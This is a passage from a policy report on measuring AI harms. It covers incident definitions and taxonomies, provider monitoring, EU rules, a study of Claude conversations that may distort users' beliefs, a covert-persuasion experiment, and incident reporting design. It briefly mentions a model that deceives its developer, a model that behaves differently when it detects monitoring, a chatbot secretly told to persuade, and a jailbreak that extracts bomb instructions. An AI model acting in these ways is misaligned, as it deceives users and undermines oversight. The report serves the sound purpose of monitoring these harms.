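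Ongoing harm is harder still to count, because it is spread over many people and a long time, with no single event to report. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an "issue", the database's term for a risk or concern without a qualifying event, until someone identifies the events behind it. A study showing that the fraud software wrongly flags shift workers twice as often as others would be an issue. If the agency's files then showed whose payments had stopped, the whole deployment could become one incident. The OECD's definition is broader, because it covers a "circumstance" as well as an event. The OECD also notes that small incidents can add up to a serious one, but gives no rule for when they do. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated and spread-out harm among the field's open problems. For ongoing harm, the number of people affected per year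 is a better measure than a count of incidents.

### A dangerous answer that the user ignored

Suppose a chatbot tells someone to mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas, but the user recognizes the danger and doesn't do it. Under the OECD's definition this is at most a hazard, because nobody was hurt. Atherton and McGregor usually treat an answer that nobody relied on as an issue or a product error. AIAAIC's definition includes potential harm, but it also refers to a public disruption or crisis, and a private conversation with no consequences hardly qualifies.

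Under all three definitions, therefore, the answer does not count as an incident. This is reasonable for a record of harm but unhelpful for preventing it, because the chatbot performed just as badly as it would have if the user had believed it. If one user in 50 acts on such an answer, there are about 49 ignored answers for every injury, and someone who could see them might have prevented the injury. Usually only the company can see them, in its logs.

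The AI Incident Database generally leaves out cases in which a system's own safeguard worked, so it can't show how often the safeguard had to act. As long as neither fails, a filter that stops ten dangerous answers a year looks the same in the database as one that stops ten million.

### A chatbot as one of several causes of a suicide

In the third case, a man with depression loses his job, stops his treatment and spends weeks talking to a chatbot that encourages his despair. He then kills himself, and his family sues the company.

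The OECD's definition covers this death if the chatbot contributed to it, because the definition includes the words "directly or indirectly". Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, which need not be the only or even the main cause. Nobody can answer that confidently about this man, but the database could still list his death because the family's allegation is enough. AIAAIC's definition sets no minimum for how much the system must have contributed.

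The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a stricter standard. It recognises an AI harm only if the harm can be "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. According to the AI Incident Database, some of its incidents do not meet CSET's definition, and the man's death could be one of them.

A broad causal test is right for deciding what to investigate, since a narrow one would discard most deaths with several causes. But if 20 deaths meet the broad test, that does not mean 20 people would have lived if the chatbot had behaved better. Many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot for something unrelated, so each record should at least include evidence of what the chatbot told them.

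### Classifying by cause and by harm

After deciding that an event counts as an incident, an analyst has to classify it. Some classification systems, or taxonomies, record why the incident happened, and others record what harm it did. The table applies four taxonomies to the wrongful arrests.

| Taxonomy | What it records | Possible labels for the arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures (cause) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure | Face recognition; neural network; too few similar faces in the training data |
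| MIT causal taxonomy (cause) | Whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release | AI system; unintentional; after release |
| CSET framework (harm) | Whether the harm is tangible, whether it has occurred, and its type | Violation of human rights and financial loss, both of which have occurred |
| MIT domain taxonomy (harm) | Which of 7 areas of risk and 24 subdivisions it belongs to | Discrimination and toxicity, or AI system safety, failures and limitations |

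Labels for causes help a regulator choose a remedy. If skewed training data led to the arrests, the regulator could require vendors to test their software on a wider range of faces. If officers treated a match as proof, it could require independent evidence before an arrest. But people outside the company and the police rarely know the cause, and news reports may not give it. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy sensibly marks each label as "known" or "potential".

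Regulators can use harm labels to judge how much an incident matters and which agency should deal with it. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* mainly divides harm into tangible (observable injury, loss or damage) and intangible. Sidhu and colleagues group the MIT domain taxonomy with CSET's, though it is less clearly about harm. When Simon Mylius used automated methods to apply the MIT taxonomy to the AI Incident Database, the largest categories were malicious actors and misuse (283 incidents) and AI system safety, failures and limitations (261). Both categories describe how the harm came about, so a regulator could not use them to find out how many people were injured. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* helps by adding ten types of harm based on CSET's work, and a severity score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

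People can reasonably disagree about how to label an incident. The arrests are a matter of discrimination if the software performs worse on darker skin, but someone who has seen only the false matches might classify them as system failures. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) describe the design of AIAAIC's taxonomy, which has nine main categories and 69 subcategories. Several people labelled the same incidents, and the group revised its definitions where the labels differed. A regulator should run the same check before it publishes a chart of incidents by type.

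Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of technologies drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories fixes this, but the new counts can't be compared with those from earlier years unless someone relabels the old records.

A database can use several taxonomies at once, because each one only adds labels to the incidents, while a definition determines which incidents are included. Two agencies with different definitions can't add up or compare their totals, however carefully they label each case. Sidhu and colleagues argue that in law, a definition also determines what a company must do. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has happened, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises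 the risk of a catastrophe without hurting anyone. The same event can therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

A shared form can at least ensure that different authorities collect the same facts. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, developed one for the OECD from four existing resources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its product recalls portal, its AI Incidents Monitor (which collects cases from the news), and the AI Incident Database. Together these contained 88 candidate criteria. Perset and colleagues kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of these resources, then added 19 to cover important details the 10 left out.

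Only seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory. An asterisk marks each of them in the sample report below, which a lawyer for some of the arrested people might file. The facts are invented, and the table leaves out 14 of the 22 optional fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title* | False face-recognition matches lead to 12 wrongful arrests |
| Description* | Over 11 months, police in one city arrested 12 people whom the software had wrongly matched to images of suspects. Prosecutors dropped every case. |
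| Relation of the AI system to the incident* | Direct cause: false matches. Overreliance: officers did not check alibis. |
| Submitter* | Lawyer at a legal aid charity |
| Supporting material* | Court records from the 12 cases |
| Severity* | Serious incident |
| Type of harm* | Human rights; psychological; economic |
| Date of first known occurrence | 3 March 2025 |
| Country | United States |
| System and version | Product name known, version unknown |
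| Developer and deployer | The vendor and the city police |
| Amount of harm | 12 people affected, with 61 days in jail between them |
| Breadth of deployment | Narrow (one city) |
| Autonomy of the system | Low: a person acts on each match |
| Action taken | Police have suspended use of the software |

The form works well for incidents with mixed causes because a submitter can select several links between the system and the incident, including "contributing factor", which would suit the suicide. The vendor might describe the same arrests as human error by the police, which is a good reason to make submitters identify themselves.

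Oddly, a report can be complete without a date, a place or the name of the system. Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report, including a victim who may not know which product the police used. But if twelve lawyers each filled in only the mandatory fields, an authority might never notice that all twelve reports concerned the same software. The framework lets countries make more fields mandatory, and they should do so for providers and deployers, who know the answers. The form also has a field for when an incident first occurred but not for when it ended, so it won't show how long a harm lasted unless the submitter volunteers this.

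The most serious omission is exposure, meaning how often the system is used. The closest field is "Breadth of deployment", but its options only range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. If the police ran 600 searches in those 11 months, one in 50 led to a wrongful arrest, compared with one in 5,000 if they ran 60,000. The lawyer would tick "narrow" in both cases and would have no way of knowing the number of searches, so adding a box to the form would do little good. The authority needs to get the figure regularly from the police or the vendor, including for periods in which nobody reports an incident.

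## Measuring harm with company data, surveys and experiments

A regulator has to combine data from different organisations to calculate a harm rate. In the face-recognition case, the police know how many searches they ran, the vendor knows which version of the software the police used, and the courts know which arrests were wrongful. The table lists the data a monitor needs, using the clinic chatbot as the example.

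| Data | What it is for | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Linking a rise in harm to an update | The provider. The clinic may know only the product's name. |
| Amount of use | Calculating exposure | The provider for all its customers, the clinic for its own patients. Nobody, if people run a downloaded model on their own computers. |
| Inputs and outputs | Seeing what the patient asked and what the chatbot answered | The provider, if it keeps logs. The platform, if the chatbot runs inside a messaging app. |
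| User group | Finding out who bears the harm, such as children or patients on a blood thinner | The clinic, for patients who log in. Nobody, for anonymous visitors. |
| Outcome | Establishing whether anyone was hurt | The hospital that treats the bleed, or the court that hears the lawsuit. Often nobody, if the harm is a false belief. |
| Safeguards in force | Telling a safeguard that failed from one that was switched off | The provider for filters on the model, the clinic for checks by staff. |

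The outcome is usually the hardest to obtain, because hospital staff treating a bleed have no particular reason to ask whether the patient used a chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem across the industry, where signs of an incident are spread among partner companies, cloud providers and developers who build on someone else's model, so nobody sees all of them. An inexpensive remedy would be for the chatbot to give each patient a reference number that encodes the date and the chatbot's version, which a doctor could copy into the medical record.

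It can also be hard to establish how much people use AI. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said employers often don't know which AI tools their staff use on personal accounts. The log also has to record which safeguards actually ran, because a record of company policy alone would have missed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

### How providers monitor their own systems

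Large providers check conversations in layers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) screens messages and replies as they are sent. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine whatever it flags. Other programs periodically search the stored logs for failures that the live classifiers missed. People review the alerts, but there can be more than they can handle.

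A classifier finds only the kinds of use that someone has specified in advance. To discover unexpected uses, a provider can summarize what people do with its system. Anthropic's tool Clio has a language model describe each conversation, groups similar descriptions, and gives analysts a summary of each group instead of the conversations. Such summaries also help measure exposure. In the last week of September 2026, for example, Anthropic found that about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But Clio's developers acknowledge that the tool can't establish what a user intended or what happened after the conversation.

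Providers also rely on complaints, which catch many problems that the software misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automatic monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The AI services also had more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

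The difference is partly due to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. The incidents were technical failures, such as slow responses and failed deployments, so the 38.3% figure doesn't estimate the share of harms to people that monitors miss. The share that only people can report is probably higher for harms, because a monitor can detect a slow server but not what a patient does after closing the chat.

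Complaints have their own bias. One participant in the NIST workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy.

### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) is the broadest account so far of what practitioners monitor and the obstacles they face. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way, under six categories.

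| Category | Question it addresses | Example for the clinic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it still recognise the brand names of common medicines? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do replies arrive promptly at every clinic? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do patients understand the advice? |
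| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can a stranger extract another patient's messages? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Does it meet the law on medical privacy? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do people in the area now see a doctor later than they used to? |

Some obstacles affect all six. Monitoring methods lack trusted standards, and organisations can't see into one another's systems. Products change faster than staff can adapt their checks, and companies have little incentive to disclose incidents. Monitoring also takes money and experts that many organisations don't have.

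Other obstacles are specific to one category. For functionality, the main obstacle is that the correct answers are known in a test but not after release. Someone has to work them out case by case, which is slow and expensive, so a gradual decline in quality is easy to miss. For security, a model might behave differently when it detects monitoring. For large-scale impacts, practitioners have not agreed on what to measure, and few can trace how people use downloaded models.

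Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not test any of the methods, so their report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult but can't show which difficulties lead to the most harm. Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers, while the reverse was true of security. Researchers may therefore be neglecting the kind of failure that Bean and colleagues found, in which patients did not get an answer that the model had.

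### What European rules require of a monitoring plan

Under the two main European texts, providers can largely choose their own methods. Article 72 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated version, requires providers of high-risk systems to include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk and, where relevant, cover the system's interactions with other AI systems. Providers that already monitor their products under certain other EU laws can add these elements to their existing plans. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

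Article 72 has two gaps that matter for measuring harm. First, the data must let the provider check whether the system still complies with the Act, which is different from measuring how many people it has hurt. A plan that tracked a medical system's accuracy but did not follow up patients might pass. Second, the article exempts police forces' sensitive operational data. If a force decided that its number of face-recognition searches was sensitive, the vendor could not calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

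Measure 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign to monitor their models, including in their own products, to find out whether the risk is still acceptable. Companies must take account of eleven example methods but don't have to use any particular one. The examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving logs.

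Neither text prescribes a method of analysis or a sample size, or requires a comparison group or a harm rate, so two providers could draw opposite conclusions from the same logs and both comply. A regulator can prevent much of this by asking for a plan that includes a specific test. For the clinic chatbot, the plan might commit the company to have a pharmacist check 500 randomly chosen replies about medicines each month, and to withdraw the latest update if more than five are dangerous. This rule would trigger a withdrawal in more than nine months out of ten if 2% of all such replies were dangerous, but in only about one month in 24 if 0.5% were.

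### Harm that users do not report

A provider's logs can contain evidence of harms that nobody has complained about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or hand over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential". A severe example is a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

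The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion.
3. The same model described the behaviour in each conversation of interest.
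4. Using the method behind Clio, software grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common type, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

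Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true figures are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report what happened afterwards.

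Complaints would have been a poor way to find these cases. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell only when users recognised the harm, as with the regretted messages. A provider that monitored only satisfaction could therefore mistake some of its most harmful conversations for its best ones.

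The percentages are less reliable than they look. The researchers found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of those given by people. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones. Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate can distort their count. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe ratings for distorted reality would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. A regulator that wants to rely on such a figure should ask for people to check a random sample of the severe ratings.

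Trends are even harder to measure. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study late 2024 to late 2025, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, but they could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

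The study also has no control group. Some of these users would have believed in a conspiracy without Claude, and logs can't show how many.

### An experiment with open and covert persuasion

An experiment can answer that kind of question because it compares people exposed to the suspected cause with similar people who aren't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the fear that a company could secretly use its chatbot to spread propaganda.

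The researchers built their own chatbot on commercial models and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation, as part of a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

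Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21. The 1-point shift is not statistically significant, since the plausible range runs from 1.6 points away from the intended answer to 3.7 points toward it.

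Low exposure accounts for part of the difference. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested topics to talk about, but the subject still never came up for 40% of the group. People assigned to the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the intended argument at least once. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the argument reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing mention seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

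The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

These results show the risk of forecasting harm from survey experiments alone. Such experiments guarantee exposure, and a regulator that used the effect of the open conversation to forecast that of a secretly biased chatbot would have been wrong by a factor of about ten. A small effect could still matter, because even a one-point shift could decide a close election. The covert result is also limited, because it concerns one fairly obscure issue and the participants were paid to chat and knew that they might encounter persuasive material. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. However, they gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train the underlying model to persuade, as a determined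 company could.

### When a survey is enough

For common harms that people can recognise, a survey with a comparison group is cheaper than an experiment. Suppose the chain of clinics asks 2,000 patients who have the chatbot, and 2,000 at clinics without it, whether they put off seeing a doctor in the past three months. If 9% of the first group and 6% of the second say yes, the difference is 3 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.4 to 4.6. Among 100,000 patients, that would mean about 3,000 more people delaying care, few of whom would appear in an incident report.

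The comparison is fair only if the two sets of clinics are otherwise alike. Clinics with long waiting lists may be more likely to buy chatbots, so it would be better to choose at random which clinics get the chatbot first. A survey of this size would not help with the bleeds, however, because they occur in only 2 of every 100,000 consultations and it would almost certainly find none.

### Giving outsiders access to company data

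Velez and colleagues built their own platform, so they didn't need any company's records. The study of Claude depended on data that Anthropic holds, and two of the study's four authors worked there, so an outsider who doubted the result could not simply repeat the study.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives independent evaluators some access. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one, companies that sign must let an adequate number of evaluators test its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, free of charge. The companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This access doesn't include users' conversations, so evaluators can learn how a model answers someone who is suicidal but not how many such people write to it. The public has to rely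 on whatever figures OpenAI and its competitors choose to release about that.

Companies have good reasons to keep conversations private. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and abuse, and times and details can still identify them after their names are removed. Companies have also promised business customers confidentiality. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold the data that matter most here, such as the number of conversations per model version. That number may interest a competitor, but it reveals little about how to build a model, and companies could give it to a regulator in confidence.

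Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, is the closest precedent. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains that it gives both authorities and "vetted" researchers a route to platforms' data. Under detailed rules adopted in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), these researchers can use internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and make their results available free of charge. A national regulator in the country where the platform is established, rather than the company, decides on each application.

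The system for giving vetted researchers access to data is slow. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some about AI features, and were still assessing them. The Commission has more readily enforced the separate duty to share public data, and has fined the social network X. If a scheme for AI took as long, a provider could replace a model before the first findings about it arrived.

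Regulators could avoid much of the delay by requesting only the access each question requires. Monthly counts of use by version and country don't identify anyone, so providers could send them routinely. For questions about content, outside researchers could write instructions for a classifier, and the company could run it on its own logs. Sharma and colleagues have published such instructions, so other providers could already use them. The researchers would still need to check a sample of the ratings against real conversations, in a secure setting or with the users' consent, but only that step would need the full vetting procedure. Auditors looking for covert persuasion may not need private data. Velez and colleagues suggest sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers become more political.

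## Designing an incident reporting system

A regulator cannot request data about a problem it has never heard of, so it also needs engineers, doctors, customers and the companies themselves to report problems. Other industries have collected such reports for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines nine of these industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes a reporting system in terms of seven design choices.

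| Choice | Options | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning brings out faults that people would otherwise hide. Accountability gives companies a reason to prevent harm. |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, their staff or governments, reporting to a company, a regulator or an agency that cannot punish | Each group sees different events. A regulator can act on a report, but people trust an agency without that power more readily. |
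| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Separate systems allow for different expertise and secrecy. A single system copes better with an event of several types. |
| How far the risk has materialised | A hazard, a hazard that people are exposed to, a near miss or harm | Harm matters most and is easiest to define. The earlier stages are more common, and a fix can still come in time. |
| Compulsion | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsion reaches companies that would rather stay silent. Voluntary reports cover events that no law thought to list. |
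| Anonymity | Open, confidential (only the recipient knows the name) or anonymous | Open reports are the easiest to check. Confidential ones protect the reporter and still allow questions. Anonymous ones protect best but rule out most follow-up. |
| What follows a report | Sharing with other organisations, publication, an audit or enforcement | Sharing and publication help others avoid the same fault. Audits and enforcement make the company responsible fix it. |

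### Why learning and accountability need separate channels

The goal of a reporting system constrains most of its other design choices. Suppose an engineer at the company behind the clinic chatbot discovers, before anyone is hurt, that since an update it no longer recognizes the brand name of a blood thinner. If she reports this and the regulator fines her company, the next engineer who finds such a fault will probably keep quiet. A regulator that wants to hear about faults early therefore has to promise not to punish those who report them. But if the promise covers everything, a company could report the same fault every year without fixing it or being fined.

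Fear of punishment can discourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be disclosed in a lawsuit. Evidence also supports accountability, including some from data breach laws. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare because the goals call for opposite designs.

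The usual solution is to build separate channels for mandatory and confidential reports. US airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to the space agency NASA, which has no enforcement power over them. With some exceptions, the FAA may not use those reports in enforcement. This restriction takes little away from the FAA, because it can still investigate a crash with its own evidence and would never have received most of the confidential reports otherwise.

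Too many reporting channels can make incident data hard to combine. This has happened in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. A single contact point helps. The US Coast Guard, for example, runs one that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each report to the agency responsible.

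### Two confidential systems run by NASA

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

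The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it but asked NASA to run it because the FAA recognised that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme, as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The system has received over 2.3 million reports and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. Analysts strip out identifying details, publish a selection of the reports and alert whoever can remove the hazard. They have sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

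The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model in 2007 for its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA has run since 2010. By August 2022, only 23 of the nearly 800 US railways had joined, according to *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Those 23 employed about 23% of eligible workers, but none of the largest freight railways took part.

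| | Aviation system | Railway system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Employees covered by an agreement between their railway, its unions and the regulator |
| Usual time limit for protection | 10 days | 3 working days |
| Who reviews the reports | Aviation experts under contract | A team from the railway, its unions and the regulator |
| Who acts on them | The FAA and others | The railway |
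| Reports in the public database, September 2022 | About 220,500 | About 17,500 |

GAO asked 14 railways outside the system why they had stayed out. Ten already had their own reporting systems. Six disliked the limits on discipline, and half of those feared that workers would report mistakes just to escape punishment. Five complained of delay, because NASA waits at least 30 days before passing on a report, to protect the person who sent it. Five doubted that the system was truly confidential. One small railway said it had so few employees and incidents that it would be hard to keep a reporter's identity secret.

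The most important difference is probably that a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's permission, while a railway worker can use the system only if the employer has joined. The largest freight railways promised to join after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reports that two and a half years later, two of them had started partial trials and none had fully joined. Talks between the railways, the unions and the regulator had ended in an impasse. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, updated in August 2026, lists 21 participants, including one large freight railway, which is still running a trial.

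The railways that stayed out of the reporting system may be missing a safety benefit. According to CBS News, the regulator found that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railways after they joined, compared with 3% at the others over the same period. However, railways chose whether to join, and those that did may have been improving anyway.

### Would the aviation model work for AI companies?

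Some of the conditions that helped in aviation would be easy to reproduce. A government could give the job of collecting reports to a research institute or an accident investigation board with no power to fine anyone. It could also let individuals report without their employer's consent, which would avoid the railways' main problem.

AI engineers would have less incentive to report than pilots, though. A pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection against losing a licence, but an AI engineer has no licence and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over trade secrets. To be useful, the protection would have to bind the employer, and several railways objected to limits on employers' power to discipline staff. Unions helped to run some of the other voluntary programmes in aviation, but Wei and Heim note that AI companies have virtually no unions.

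Confidentiality would also be harder to keep. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so people could guess the source of a report, as managers could at the small railway. A description of an unusual failure might identify the model, and perhaps the team that worked on it, even if the report left out the model's name. The recipient could withhold some details or combine several reports before publishing, but the warning would then be slower and vaguer.

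Wei and Heim add that competition makes AI developers reluctant to share information about their models, and that harms from general-purpose AI cross many industries. This spread across industries matters less where many products use the same model, because a fault found in a medical chatbot may well affect a legal one. On balance, a confidential channel for AI is worth building, but it should not be expected to receive 10,000 reports a month. Even a few dozen good reports a year from inside the leading companies would give a regulator information it could not get any other way.

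### Near misses and missing reports

Confidential channels are useful largely because many errors hurt nobody and no law requires anyone to report them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Other hospitals have found very different shares. *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* counted 782 harmless incidents among 1,973 reports, or 40%. In *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*, a South African study, 18% of incidents caused no harm and another 9.5% were near misses. Patients may report fewer harmless errors because they rarely see the ones that staff catch in time. Because the share depends on who reports and what they notice, a regulator can't use the 82% to estimate near misses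 from its own harm reports.

Reports of AI near misses could also overwhelm the people who read them. Every dangerous answer that a filter blocks is arguably a near miss, and a large provider may have millions. It makes more sense to follow the AI Incident Database's rule and ask for individual reports only when something outside the system prevented the harm. A monthly total is enough for the blocked answers. Wei and Heim find general agreement that authorities should not punish people for reporting their own near misses.

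Reports from several sources can fill one another's gaps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% that someone else had already sent.

That 91% applies only to commercial aircraft. *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (AviationPros, 2015) describes a study by the same expert, Richard Dolbeer, which found that 47% of all wildlife strikes between 2009 and 2013 were reported. Presumably private pilots and small airfields report far less often than airlines. An AI regulator could similarly easily end up with nearly complete reports from five large providers and almost none from thousands of small deployers.

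### What to make compulsory

Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reporting for a few narrowly defined, severe events and leaving other reporting voluntary. A broad duty to report produces many trivial reports, and staff may overlook the serious ones among them.

A vague duty is worse, because companies can argue their way out of it. Wei and Heim describe how the US road safety regulator had not made clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety, but one later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. Current AI laws have similar gaps. A list of named events, such as "a death" or "an arrest based on a false match", leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "significant harm".

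The authority also needs to hear about a severe event before anyone understands its cause. Wei and Heim suggest that the company file a short first report soon after discovering the event, which it can correct and complete later. Gailmard and colleagues point to 72-hour deadlines in a US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure and in the EU's data protection law.

Most existing incident reporting systems do not accept reports of both safety and rights incidents. Separating them would be awkward for AI, because one faulty fraud-detection system can violate claimants' rights and leave them without money for medicine. Accepting both in one place and sending each report to the right specialist is simpler. Reports of security flaws need more secrecy, because attackers can use a published description as instructions.

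### Reports from users and outside researchers

People tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a faulty product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency, with some reporting to more than one. If AI users behave similarly, a government hotline on its own would miss about nine in ten of their complaints. A patient who gets bad advice from a clinic's chatbot would tell the clinic, so the clinic should be required to pass the complaint on.

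Many complaints never reach an incident reporting system in a useful form. Wei and Heim found that some model developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred. A thumbs-down button records that a user was unhappy, but not whether the answer was dull or put someone in hospital.

Outside researchers often find hazards before anyone is hurt. Suppose a researcher discovers a sentence that makes three companies' chatbots explain how to build a bomb. If she publishes it immediately, criminals can use it. If she tells only one company, the other two companies' chatbots stay vulnerable. If she fears a lawsuit, she may tell nobody.

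Cybersecurity has a procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports the flaw privately, and the affected companies get time to fix it before the public learns about it. A coordinator can find out who else is affected and help if a company ignores the report. One of the oldest coordinators is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which Gailmard and colleagues trace to the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the early internet in 1988.

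The procedure fits AI imperfectly. Companies can often patch a flaw in ordinary software, but Wei and Heim point out that AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A flaw may therefore remain unfixed when the deadline arrives. The coordinator could then publish the danger and the names of the affected products but withhold the prompt that triggers the flaw. That would keep some pressure on the companies without giving criminals the method.

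### A design for a mid-sized country

The table shows one possible design, with three channels, for a hypothetical country of 20 million people that uses many AI products but builds few.

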